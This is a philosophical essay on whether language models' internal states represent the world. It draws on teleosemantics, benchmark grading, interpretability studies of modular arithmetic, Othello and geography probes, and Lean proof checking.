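We need a standard of success to call the July answer a failure. Users have one, because they want to know who the mayor is. Developers may have designed the model to answer correctly, but their intentions already have content, so a teleosemanticist who wants to explain content without presupposing it will look instead at how training changes the weights, since this resembles how feedback changes an animal's habits.

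In the first stage, training on text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In the Westbrook example, the penalty is 0.17 if the document continues with "Ruiz" and 2.2 if it continues with "Lang", regardless of who the mayor is. If a newspaper had printed "Lang" by mistake in February, training would have adjusted the weights to make "Lang" more probable at that point. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that there is no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth.

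Shea's rule is that a state represents whichever of its correlates explains the system's success without help from the others. What people write about Westbrook directly explains why the model predicts the next word well, whereas who governs Westbrook explains it only if we add that people usually write the truth. By this rule, training on text alone would give the model states that represent what documents say.

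Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It could become very good at predicting the next word, so learning to predict text doesn't in itself require any relation to the world.

Training might still indirectly favor states that track the world. Real documents describe a world, so a state that tracked it might help a model predict documents it had never seen. A teleosemanticist could then say that training kept the state because it tracked the world, much as a state that represents an edge may have the function of helping to represent an object. This explanation would first require evidence that the model has such a state and that the state helps prediction because it tracks the world.

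Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a form of post-training that rewards the answers a checker accepts, lets a teleosemanticist make the stronger claim that the model has the function of producing correct answers. Suppose the model answers the same question "Lang" five times and "Ruiz" three times, and the checker accepts only "Ruiz". Training will shift the weights toward "Ruiz" even if more documents in the corpus name Lang. The model then has that function because training stabilizes correct answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument about training on people's ratings of whether a model's answers are true.

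Grindrod objects that this stage is a relatively marginal part of training. Models that had learned only from text already wrote impressively, and Grindrod finds it odd that a small adjustment should determine whether a model has content. But the size of the adjustment matters less than what it selects for. Wiring a temperature detector into a thermostat is also a small change, yet it gives the detector its function. Grindrod's point also depends on how models were built at the time, and developers have since come to rely more on this stage.

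The harder problem is that the reward depends on the checker's verdict, which can differ from the truth. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took questions whose answers change over time from five popular tests and compared the reference answers with the facts in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date. One test still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Developers who used such a test to reward a model would train it to answer "China".

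A teleosemanticist can reply that outdated reference answers are errors in a process that works because most references are true. But agreement with the reference explains every reward, while truth explains a reward only if we add that the reference is true. By Shea's rule, the function would therefore be to match the reference. The reply is more convincing when the check doesn't depend on a stored answer, such as when a program runs the model's code to test whether it works.

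Grading can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than saying "I don't know". They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a wrong answer. The same guess would then earn 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average. Under the usual grading, a habit of guessing can be successful even when most of the guesses are false, like the rabbit that runs from every rustle. Burge's root mismatch between accuracy and usefulness can therefore arise in machines too.

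### True words without inner content

Even if we judge a model's success by whether its answers are correct, its inner states may not represent anything outside it. Kalai and colleagues mention a simple program that would never hallucinate. It has a look-up table of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Asked for the chemical symbol for gold, the program finds the question in its table and prints "Au".

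The answer is correct because "Au" is the symbol for gold. This explanation uses broad content, since what "Au" stands for depends on how chemists use it. But that content belongs to a public symbol, and the explanation doesn't require anything between the question and the answer to represent gold. The table can be reliable too, if the person who compiled it checked the entries. There is also a causal chain from the world to the table's answer. An entry for Westbrook's mayor would have been right in April and wrong in July, like the frozen model's answer.

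The birthday question shows how much an answer's meaning depends on public convention. One of the model's three answers was "03-07", which meant July 3 because the prompt asked for the day first. An American reader who expected the month first would read it as March 7. As with Egan's answering machines, what the output means, and so whether it is correct, can vary with the surroundings while the machine stays the same.

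Grindrod argues that philosophers who ask whether language models mean anything should start from words, not from theories of mental content, which try to explain how a thought or perception comes to be about something. A speaker can rely on a language that already exists, so using a word meaningfully takes less than having a thought from scratch. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, but Grindrod thinks a language model does use the sentences it produces.

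One theory Grindrod applies is that of the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers have dealings with the person or thing and can add to what their community associates with the name. Consumers pick up that information and rely on it when they use the name, as we all do with "Aristotle". Language models would be only consumers. On this view, the model's "Ruiz" refers to Ruiz because the people of Westbrook use the name for her.

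Millikan's theory requires even less of the user. A word survives because its use serves both speakers and hearers, and a new instance has the word's function if it belongs to the same history of copying. Grindrod thinks a language model's outputs belong to that history because training on text captures the factors that lead people to use a word. A program that chose each word based only on the previous one would miss those factors, so its outputs would not belong.

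A look-up table might pass this test. Someone typed "Au" into the table because of what it means, so the symbol's function helps to explain why the program prints it. If this is right, the table's answers are as meaningful as the model's. Grindrod's account would then explain how a model's answer can be true, but it would not be enough to show that there is broad content inside the model.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) discusses experiments showing that language models don't work entirely like look-up tables. Researchers gave a model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with color names, then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the scheme, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colors stayed the same. The model was unlikely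 to have seen these pairs before, yet it scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the pairs at random, it scored only 13%. The model must have used the relations between the colors, since remembered pairs would not have helped.

This rules out the table but not a model whose states represent only text. The model could have learned the color relations from the way people write about colors and color codes, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether models represent features of text or of the wider world. Yetman also points out that correct answers are an unreliable guide to representation. A driver who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost but still has a map. Similarly, a model with accurate inner states might give false answers. A table can also give true answers without having such states.

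Yetman asks for evidence of four things before counting a state as a representation of something: that the state carries information about that thing, that the system can use the information, that using it enables the system to behave suitably in a range of conditions, and that the state helps cause the behavior. For Westbrook, researchers would look for a state that correlated with Ruiz being mayor, regardless of the question's wording or language. If they altered the state, the model's answers to related questions, such as who chairs the town council or who signs its bylaws, should change to match.

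A state that represented only what documents say about Westbrook could pass all these tests. To distinguish it from a state that represents the facts about Westbrook, researchers would need cases in which the documents are wrong. They might train a model on a corpus where most documents repeat an error but others contain enough evidence to correct it, and check whether the state matches the majority of documents or the facts. They would also have to show that training had kept the state because it matched the facts.

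Even then, no measurement of the model's activity could establish by itself that the content was broad. If engineers on a Twin Earth trained a model in exactly the same way on a corpus identical to ours, the two models would have the same weights. Their activity would match on every question, although one model's answers would be about our Canberra and the other's about the twin city. Experiments can show that a model's states track the world and that its answers depend on those states. Whether the two models' inner states also differ in content depends on whether a theory like Shea's, in which training history helps determine content, is right.

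## Correct answers in arithmetic and mathematics

When identical models on Earth and Twin Earth print "Canberra", the word can refer to different cities. Arithmetic seems to work differently. The remainder when 100 + 50 is divided by 113 is 37 on both planets and at any time, so the correct answer is the same for both models. Egan allowed for this difference in a 1999 footnote to her claim that broad content is appropriate for computational states, where she lists theories of our arithmetical abilities as "obvious exceptions".

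### Adding by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add modulo 113, that is, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The main network was a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, with a single layer.

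The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. At first it got only those questions right, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Unlike birthdays, sums follow a pattern, and the researchers set out to find how the network used it.

Imagine a pointer on a dial. To represent a number, turn the pointer that many times by a fixed angle. The network used five such angles, or frequencies, and in one of them each step is 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. A hundred steps leave the pointer at 140.2 degrees and fifty steps leave it at 70.1 degrees. The network's first stage gives the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The next stages combine them according to a rule from school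 trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This gives −0.864, the cosine of 210.3 degrees, and a similar rule gives the sine. The pointer is now where 150 steps would have left it. To score a possible answer, the last stage in effect turns the pointer back by that many steps and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. The highest score is 1, which occurs when the pointer returns to its starting position, as it does after 37 steps back.

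One frequency isn't enough to pick out 37 clearly. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full circle, so 45 scores 0.998 at that frequency, close to 37's score of 1. At the other four frequencies, 45 scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five frequencies counted equally, the total would be about 1.4 for 45 and 5 for 37.

Nanda and colleagues found that sums of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them.

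### Reading the states as numbers

This account explains why the symbol "37" gets the highest score. Cosines appear in it only as measurements of the network's activity, like voltages in an engineer's description of a circuit. Someone could follow it even if they believed that the symbols stood for colors rather than numbers.

To explain why "37" is correct, we also have to read the symbols as numbers and know that the task is to add them modulo 113. Then the trigonometric rule explains the network's successes in general. Turns combine the way remainders add, so the pointer always lands on the position for the sum.

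The process inside a second network can be interpreted in more than one way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, which it does by turning multiplication into addition. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113. For example, 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 40, and 3⁸ leaves 7. To multiply 40 by 7, we can add the exponents to get 15, and 3¹⁵ leaves 54, the same remainder as 40 × 7 = 280.

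These exponents add modulo 112, so we could use a network that adds modulo 112 to multiply modulo 113 by changing what its symbols stand for. "7" would stand for 40, "8" for 7 and "15" for 54. The network itself would not change, and its answers would be correct both as sums under the old meanings and as products under the new ones. But if we kept the symbols' usual meanings and used it to multiply 7 by 8, its answer "15" would be wrong. Like Peacocke's machine that adds a stroke or doubles a number, the network is correct or mistaken only relative to what its symbols represent.

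Even if we insist that Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, we can read its symbols in more than one way. Each symbol could stand for twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then "100" would stand for 87, "50" for 100 and "37" for 74, and the network's answer of "37" to "100" plus "50" would still be correct, since 87 + 100 = 187, which leaves 74. We could also multiply by 3, or by any other whole number up to 112. Only the way people use the numerals settles which reading is right. But the network adds correctly on all 112 readings, so we need only the pattern they have in common to explain its success. The network's internal duplicates share that pattern.

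Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes the mathematical content of a mechanism's states from their cognitive content, which concerns things like edges and the positions of objects. On her view, mathematical content doesn't vary with the mechanism's surroundings. The mechanism can still be wrong, for instance if it malfunctions and gives the wrong value.

She also thinks that theories which trace content to causes or evolutionary functions can't explain how a state comes to represent a number. The difficulty is clear if content depends on correlation. A model's state can correlate with who is mayor of Westbrook because mayors change, but no state can correlate with the fact that 100 + 50 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113, because that fact never changes. Arithmetic also has no counterpart to the claim that the model would have printed "Lang" if Lang had won the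 election.

But a state can correlate with the numbers in the question, which do vary. If the question had been 100 + 51, the pointer would have stopped one step further and the network would have printed "38". Shea's other exploitable relation, structural correspondence, also seems to fit, because the way the turns combine matches the way the numbers add. But he defines it as a match with things in the world, so he would have to extend it to numbers.

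### Proving that a network is accurate

Researchers can turn an account of a network's mechanism into a proof that the network is usually right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the networks averaged 99.92% correct. Trying every input is also a proof, but it is very long and requires no knowledge of how the network works.

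The networks paid more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that got the most attention. Each step up in size multiplied the attention by about 3.4. The researchers proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is right on all other inputs. They used facts like these to devise 102 proof strategies, and the table gives the average results for four of them.

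| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to skip most of those | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally guarantee less, because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the account of the mechanism leaves out. The omitted parts may do little harm in practice, but if nobody knows how their errors combine, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. They also found that among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave better guarantees.

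A proof of accuracy needs a standard of correctness, which the network's weights don't supply. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on problems such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Their checking program takes in the weights, an account of the mechanism, and the rule for combining rearrangements, which defines the correct answers. It returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong account can make this bound uselessly low but never too high. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as trying every input.

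In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had identified the inputs and outputs of the middle of such a network, but not how it computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve, which gives the required cosine. They proved that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3–5%. Even a good explanation can therefore leave a large gap between what is true of a network and what anyone can prove about it.

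*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test any explanation of a network's mechanism, since they measure the explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Extending them to language models is hard. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how one could in principle derive a proof automatically, using a tool that breaks down a model's activity into features shared across layers. This method gave informative guarantees about single layers of a small model that writes simple stories, but not about the whole model.

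Networks far smaller than that are still hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, meant to challenge anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about such networks, Hilton (2026) proposes a more modest goal: researchers should try to estimate a network's error by reasoning about its weights, at least as accurately as they could by using the same amount of computing to test it on samples.

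Tests on sampled inputs can miss errors, however. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined networks whose computations researchers can convert into readable programs. Some of these programs had a perfect score on sampled tests, but a formal checker found inputs on which they failed. The checker was practical only for small sets of possible inputs.

These guarantees hold wherever and whenever someone runs the network, because the rule that defines a correct answer never changes. A similar proof about the model that names Westbrook's mayor could show only that its answers match a given list, and an election can make that list out of date.

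### What a proof checker establishes

AI systems also write mathematical proofs, which a computer can check without any information about the world. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) used Lean to check its theorems about what a one-layer transformer can compute, partly to guard against "hallucinated proofs".

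The kernel of a proof assistant fits Fodor's methodological solipsism as well as anything does, because it responds only to the form of what it reads. A copy on Twin Earth would accept the same proofs. When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, which the proof takes for granted. The rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, so the statement is true if the axioms are, whatever the computer's surroundings. This explanation still involves content, because only something with content can be true.

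Lean's kernel checks only whether results follow from the axioms, so people have to judge the axioms themselves. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a paper on a method for training neural networks, used Lean to check all five of its theoretical results. Lean's library lacked some standard results that the proofs needed, so the researchers added them as axioms, with references to their proofs. If they had copied one of these wrongly, the kernel wouldn't have detected the mistake.

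People also have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. In the project on transformers, a Lean expert compared each formal statement with the ordinary claim it was meant to express. The two can easily differ. For example, Lean's subtraction for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so the kernel will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is correct, but someone who read the minus sign in the usual way would think that Lean had proved something false.

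### Does mathematical content depend on a community?

An externalist can argue that surroundings matter in mathematics too, because a community settles what mathematical words mean. A little over a century ago, some mathematicians still counted 1 as a prime number. Suppose, adapting Burge's arthritis example, that Tom picked up the word "prime" at school without learning its definition, and believes that 1 is prime. His belief is false, because mathematicians now exclude 1. If he had been the same inside but had lived in a community that counted 1 as prime, he would have had a different belief, which would have been true.

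Egan doesn't answer this argument. Her exception for arithmetic comes after a sentence about both the physical and the social environment, but it is much easier to defend for the physical environment. A planet's people would mean something different by "prime" if their definitions were different, but not if only its rivers or metals were.

The externalist's argument shows less than the examples about water and Canberra do, though. The community determines which belief Tom has, but whether that belief is true then depends only on arithmetic. In Westbrook, by contrast, even when we know that "Ruiz" refers to Ruiz, we still have to find out who the mayor is.

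The argument is probably also weaker for large language models than for people. Tom could be the same inside in both communities only because he never learned the definition of "prime". A large model's corpus contains many definitions and uses of the word. People who counted 1 as a prime would write different textbooks, and training on those would produce different weights, so two models with the same weights are unlikely to belong to communities that define the word differently. Canberra and its twin city, by contrast, can differ even if people write exactly the same things about them.

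The argument from success to broad content starts from the claim that success is a relation between a system and its world. In pure mathematics, this is true only if the world includes numbers. Even then, the numbers are the same for both twins. To explain why an answer is correct, we still need to know which numbers or propositions it represents, but that content need not differ between twins unless their communities use the words or symbols differently.

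This exception doesn't apply when the numbers measure something. Egan discusses a theory that the brain guides reaching by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target. She notes that a sailor looking for buried treasure could do the same subtraction. If the treasure is 3 km east and 4 km north of the port, and the ship is 1 km east and 1 km north of it, the sailor has to go 2 km east and 3 km north. If the map is wrong, the subtraction can still be correct, but the sailor will dig in the wrong place. To explain why a sailor with a good map finds the treasure, we have to say that the numbers represent the positions of this ship and this treasure, which is broad content.

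## Experiments on whether a model's internal states track the world

Researchers have looked inside language models for activity that varies with facts about the world and that the model uses to produce its answers. Their two main methods are to infer a property of the world from the activity and to change the activity to see whether the answers change.

### Reading a state and changing it

The experiments read a model's activity with a probe, a small program that uses the activity to estimate some property of whatever the text is about. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activity after it reads a city's name consists of three numbers. They are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5 for London, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.32 for Madrid, and 3.5, 1.3 and 0.22 for Oslo. A simple probe multiplies each number by a fixed amount and adds the results. With multipliers of 10, 20 and −5, the sums are 51.5, 40.4 and 59.9, which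 are the cities' latitudes.

This proves little so far, because three multipliers can fit almost any three latitudes. Researchers test the probe on a city they left out when they chose the multipliers. If Rome's numbers are 2.3, 1.0 and 0.3, the probe gives 41.5, close to the true latitude of 41.9. In a real model, the activity consists of thousands of numbers, and researchers fit the probe to thousands of names.

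A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about latitude, but not that the model uses it. The activity may be like the ear twitch that accompanies food on the left without helping the animal find it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could mislead researchers about a network that receives lists of moves in a board game. The network's activity might only preserve the list. A complex probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the position from the list, in which case only the probe would be tracking the board. Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple.

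Even a simple probe may pick up the wrong property. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann fitted probes to a language model's activity as it processed true and false statements. The probes distinguished the two well, but when the researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently detected a property that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in their negations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, and that drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network still requires care.

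The other tool is intervention. In the example, researchers could add 1.8 to the first of Rome's three numbers, so that the probe reads 59.5, roughly the latitude of Oslo. They could then let the model finish its computation and ask whether Rome is north of Paris. If the answer changes from no to yes, the model's answers depend on that number. Adding 0.9 to the second number would change the probe's reading by the same amount, but the answer would stay the same if the model doesn't use that number, so the probe alone can't show which numbers the model uses.

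Only interventions bear on what explains success, because if a model would have given the same correct answer whatever the state had been, the state's match with the world didn't help it answer correctly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Their example is models that refuse harmful requests. Finding activity that predicts refusal shows an association. Changing the activity and seeing more refusals shows an effect, though only for the kinds of request tested. Showing that a particular request would have been refused if the activity had been different takes still more evidence.

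A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a state may contribute to an answer even if the network would give the same answer without it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Networks often have backups of this sort. Researchers can at least run a network again on the same input and remove first one candidate, then the other, then both.

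### A network that predicts Othello moves

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with the same design as a language model to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own color, and the trapped discs then change color. Most of their work used 20 million games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received each square's name as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about the rules or about which squares were next to each other.

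On games it had not seen, the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that begin with the move C5. On games with any opening, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. Yetman takes this, like the color experiment, as evidence that such networks don't work like look-up tables.

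A critic could suggest a looser table that groups similar inputs. Yetman imagines a translation program that stores "chaton" as the French for "kitten" and recognizes words by their pairs of letters. Given the new word "kitty", it would find that three of the pairs match "kitten" and print "chaton". Yetman answers that such a program does use representations, because it compares the input with stored features of earlier inputs. This is a fair answer to someone who denies that models represent anything, but pairs of letters are features of text, so the answer doesn't help show that a model represents kittens.

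To test whether the Othello network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which had one extra layer, misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network.

The researchers then changed the network's activity until the probe's output matched a different board, for instance one with a white disc at E6 turned black, and had the network predict the next move. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the ten moves the network rated most likely and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per board. Each wrong choice counts as two errors, because an illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so the network made about one wrong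 choice in every 17 boards. When they left the activity alone and scored the network's predictions against the altered board, the average was 2.68 errors.

A repeat of the test used 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the change and 2.59 without it. No stored list of games could have supplied the moves for these boards, so the network must have been using its record of the board to choose them.

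*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the simple probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. These roles swap on every move, so activity that goes with a black disc on one turn goes with a white disc on the next. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" works well, and adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity is enough to change which player the network records as a disc's owner.

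In later work, Yetman reports that toward the end of a game the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can usually pick one without representing who owns which disc. At that stage its record of the board is accurate but does little to explain why the move is legal.

Several groups have extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them developed similar internal layouts of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. Many move sequences are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello but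 lead to different boards. While a sequence is legal in both games, the network's activity is the same whichever game the sequence came from, so no record of the squares where the boards differ could be accurate for both games. Changing the activity in the middle layers switched which game's rules the network applied.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on two copies of Othello in which the same squares had different symbols. Before any alignment, the network's internal representations of the two boards had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set of representations, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random numbers aligned in the same way. The network had learned the same arrangement from both sets of symbols.

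However, a shared arrangement doesn't determine which square each state is about. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the game unchanged, so the arrangement of the network's states matches the board equally well in either orientation. A state that corresponds to C4 in one orientation corresponds to F5 in the other. Something besides structure has to link the state to C4, such as the fact that the network receives the symbol "C4" as input when someone plays there.

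These experiments give the clearest evidence that a network's success depends on an internal record of something it never receives as input. But unlike the identity of Westbrook's mayor, the state of the Othello board follows entirely from the list of moves and the rules, as a sum follows from the numbers added. The 20 million computer-generated games had no physical board at all. Evidence that internal states track the wider world has to come from models trained on text about real things.

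### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and artworks through existing language models, mainly Meta's Llama-2 family, which is now several generations old. They recorded the models' internal activity at the end of each name and fitted simple probes to predict a location or date from it.

The table gives their results for the largest model, which had 70 billion weights. The fit is 1 if the probe predicts every location or date exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. The last two columns measure error as the proportion of other names that the probe placed closer to a name's true location or date than it placed that name. Random guessing would give 0.5.

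| Names | How many | Fit | Error, region or period included | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures, by death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books, by release | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
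| News headlines, by publication | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column reports a check on whether the geography is in the model or only in the probe. Suppose the model has no map and only marks which country a place is in, with one number that is 1 for places in France and 0 elsewhere, another for places in Japan, and so on. A probe could multiply the French number by 46 and the Japanese number by 36 and estimate latitude well for every town in both countries. The geography would then be in the probe, because the researchers supplied the latitudes when they fitted it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, since a probe that relied on country markers would have no multiplier for the missing country.

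The predictions for countries left out of the probes' training data were worse but still much better than chance. The probes tended to put a country in the right direction from the others but not in its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned something like a map, and said that a more elaborate set of markers, for regions that cross borders, could also explain it. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the probes' accuracy, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name reduced it considerably. Because the probes alone didn't show that the model used the information, they also searched for individual neurons that responded to place or date and ran some basic interventions on them.

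In 2026 *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* returned to the same data on songs, films, books and American places with a more flexible probe. This probe can find a curve in the activity along which dates increase, not only a straight line, and can find a curved surface for places. It found both the curve and the curved surface in the smallest Llama-2 model.

Other tests have shown that a model can answer well without a coherent map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues described a network trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave legal turns and reached the destination, but the street plan implied by its answers included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 Vafa's group trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted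 their paths very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the results didn't fit Newton's law of gravity.

The taxi network was reliable without detours, but it would have been wrong to explain its success by an accurate map. The detours revealed this because a good map would have helped the network handle them, while memorized habits would not. Similarly, finding latitudes in Llama-2's activity with a probe doesn't show that its correct answers about geography come from a map.

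### When a match explains success

The Othello and geography studies both found structural correspondences, like the one between a rat's place cells and its maze. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that such a correspondence could give a model's states content about the real world, but only if the model exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He takes this condition largely from Shea, who requires the same of exploitable relations in animals.

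Williams is responding to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics listens in until it can predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It has never come across a coconut and can't connect the word with one, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the messages. They think the same is true of a model trained only on text.

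Structural correspondence doesn't seem to require contact with the world, because a map can match a country without ever having been in contact with it. But matches are easy to find. Williams borrows Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in color. Someone could probably pair the neurons with objects so that the differences in shade matched some relation among the objects, but the shades represent nothing because the brain doesn't respond to them. Williams therefore requires that the model's processing respond to the internal relations, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the things in question.

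On the first requirement he discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At a certain layer, the model added a list of numbers to its activity, which turned a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". The researchers saved this list and added it to the model's activity in other cases. A state that would have produced "China" then tended toward "Beijing", and one that would have produced "Somalia" toward "Mogadishu". Often the right capital only rose in the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases nothing improved. Still, the result suggests that at least some relations among states affect what the model prints.

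For the second requirement, Williams gives two rival explanations of any match between a model's states and the world. The match may be a coincidence, or it may be a by-product of the model exploiting a match between its states and the statistics of text, which themselves match the world.

Coincidence is a greater worry in larger models, because the number of accidental correlations between a model's activity and other properties grows with the model's size, as Gröger and colleagues proved. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities between models that others had reported disappeared, although some smaller-scale ones remained. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite the proof in criticizing the idea that large models resemble each other inside because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They add that even a real similarity can't determine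 what a state represents, since a state may correlate with many things at once. Pure coincidence is an unlikely explanation of Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, however, because they were tested on names left out of the fitting, such as those from the missing countries.

A stronger rival explanation is that the model inherits the match from patterns in its text. Suppose that in a large collection of text, "winter" appears near another "winter" 4 times in every thousand, near "spring" 2 times, near "summer" once and near "autumn" 2 times, and that the other seasons follow the same pattern. If we treat each season's four counts as coordinates, neighboring seasons are 3.2 units apart and opposite ones 4.2. A square with sides of 3.2 has a diagonal of about 4.5, so the seasons lie nearly at the corners of a square, in the right order. A program could produce this arrangement by counting words, without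 any data about the weather.

How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this is enough to make simple language models arrange the months in a circle. By similar reasoning, they predict that years will lie along a smooth curve and that a probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. The predictions also fit large language models.

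But Karkada and colleagues also found that the circle remained when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They explain this by a hidden variable that governs how words occur. For months, this could be the time of year, since "January" appears near "snow" and "July" near "beaches" whether or not any sentence mentions both months. So the text has this pattern because the world has seasons. This makes it hard to treat the world and the text as competing explanations of how the match arose, and they compete only as explanations of why the match is useful to the model.

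What is useful depends on the model's task, and a model that only receives and prints text may have no task beyond text. This is a version of the octopus problem. Williams imagines a decision to move Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków. If most people haven't heard the news and still write "Warsaw", a model that prints "Warsaw" predicts the text correctly but names the wrong capital. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to determine its task. Williams answers that training on people's ratings can make being right about Poland part of the task, even though the model only prints words.

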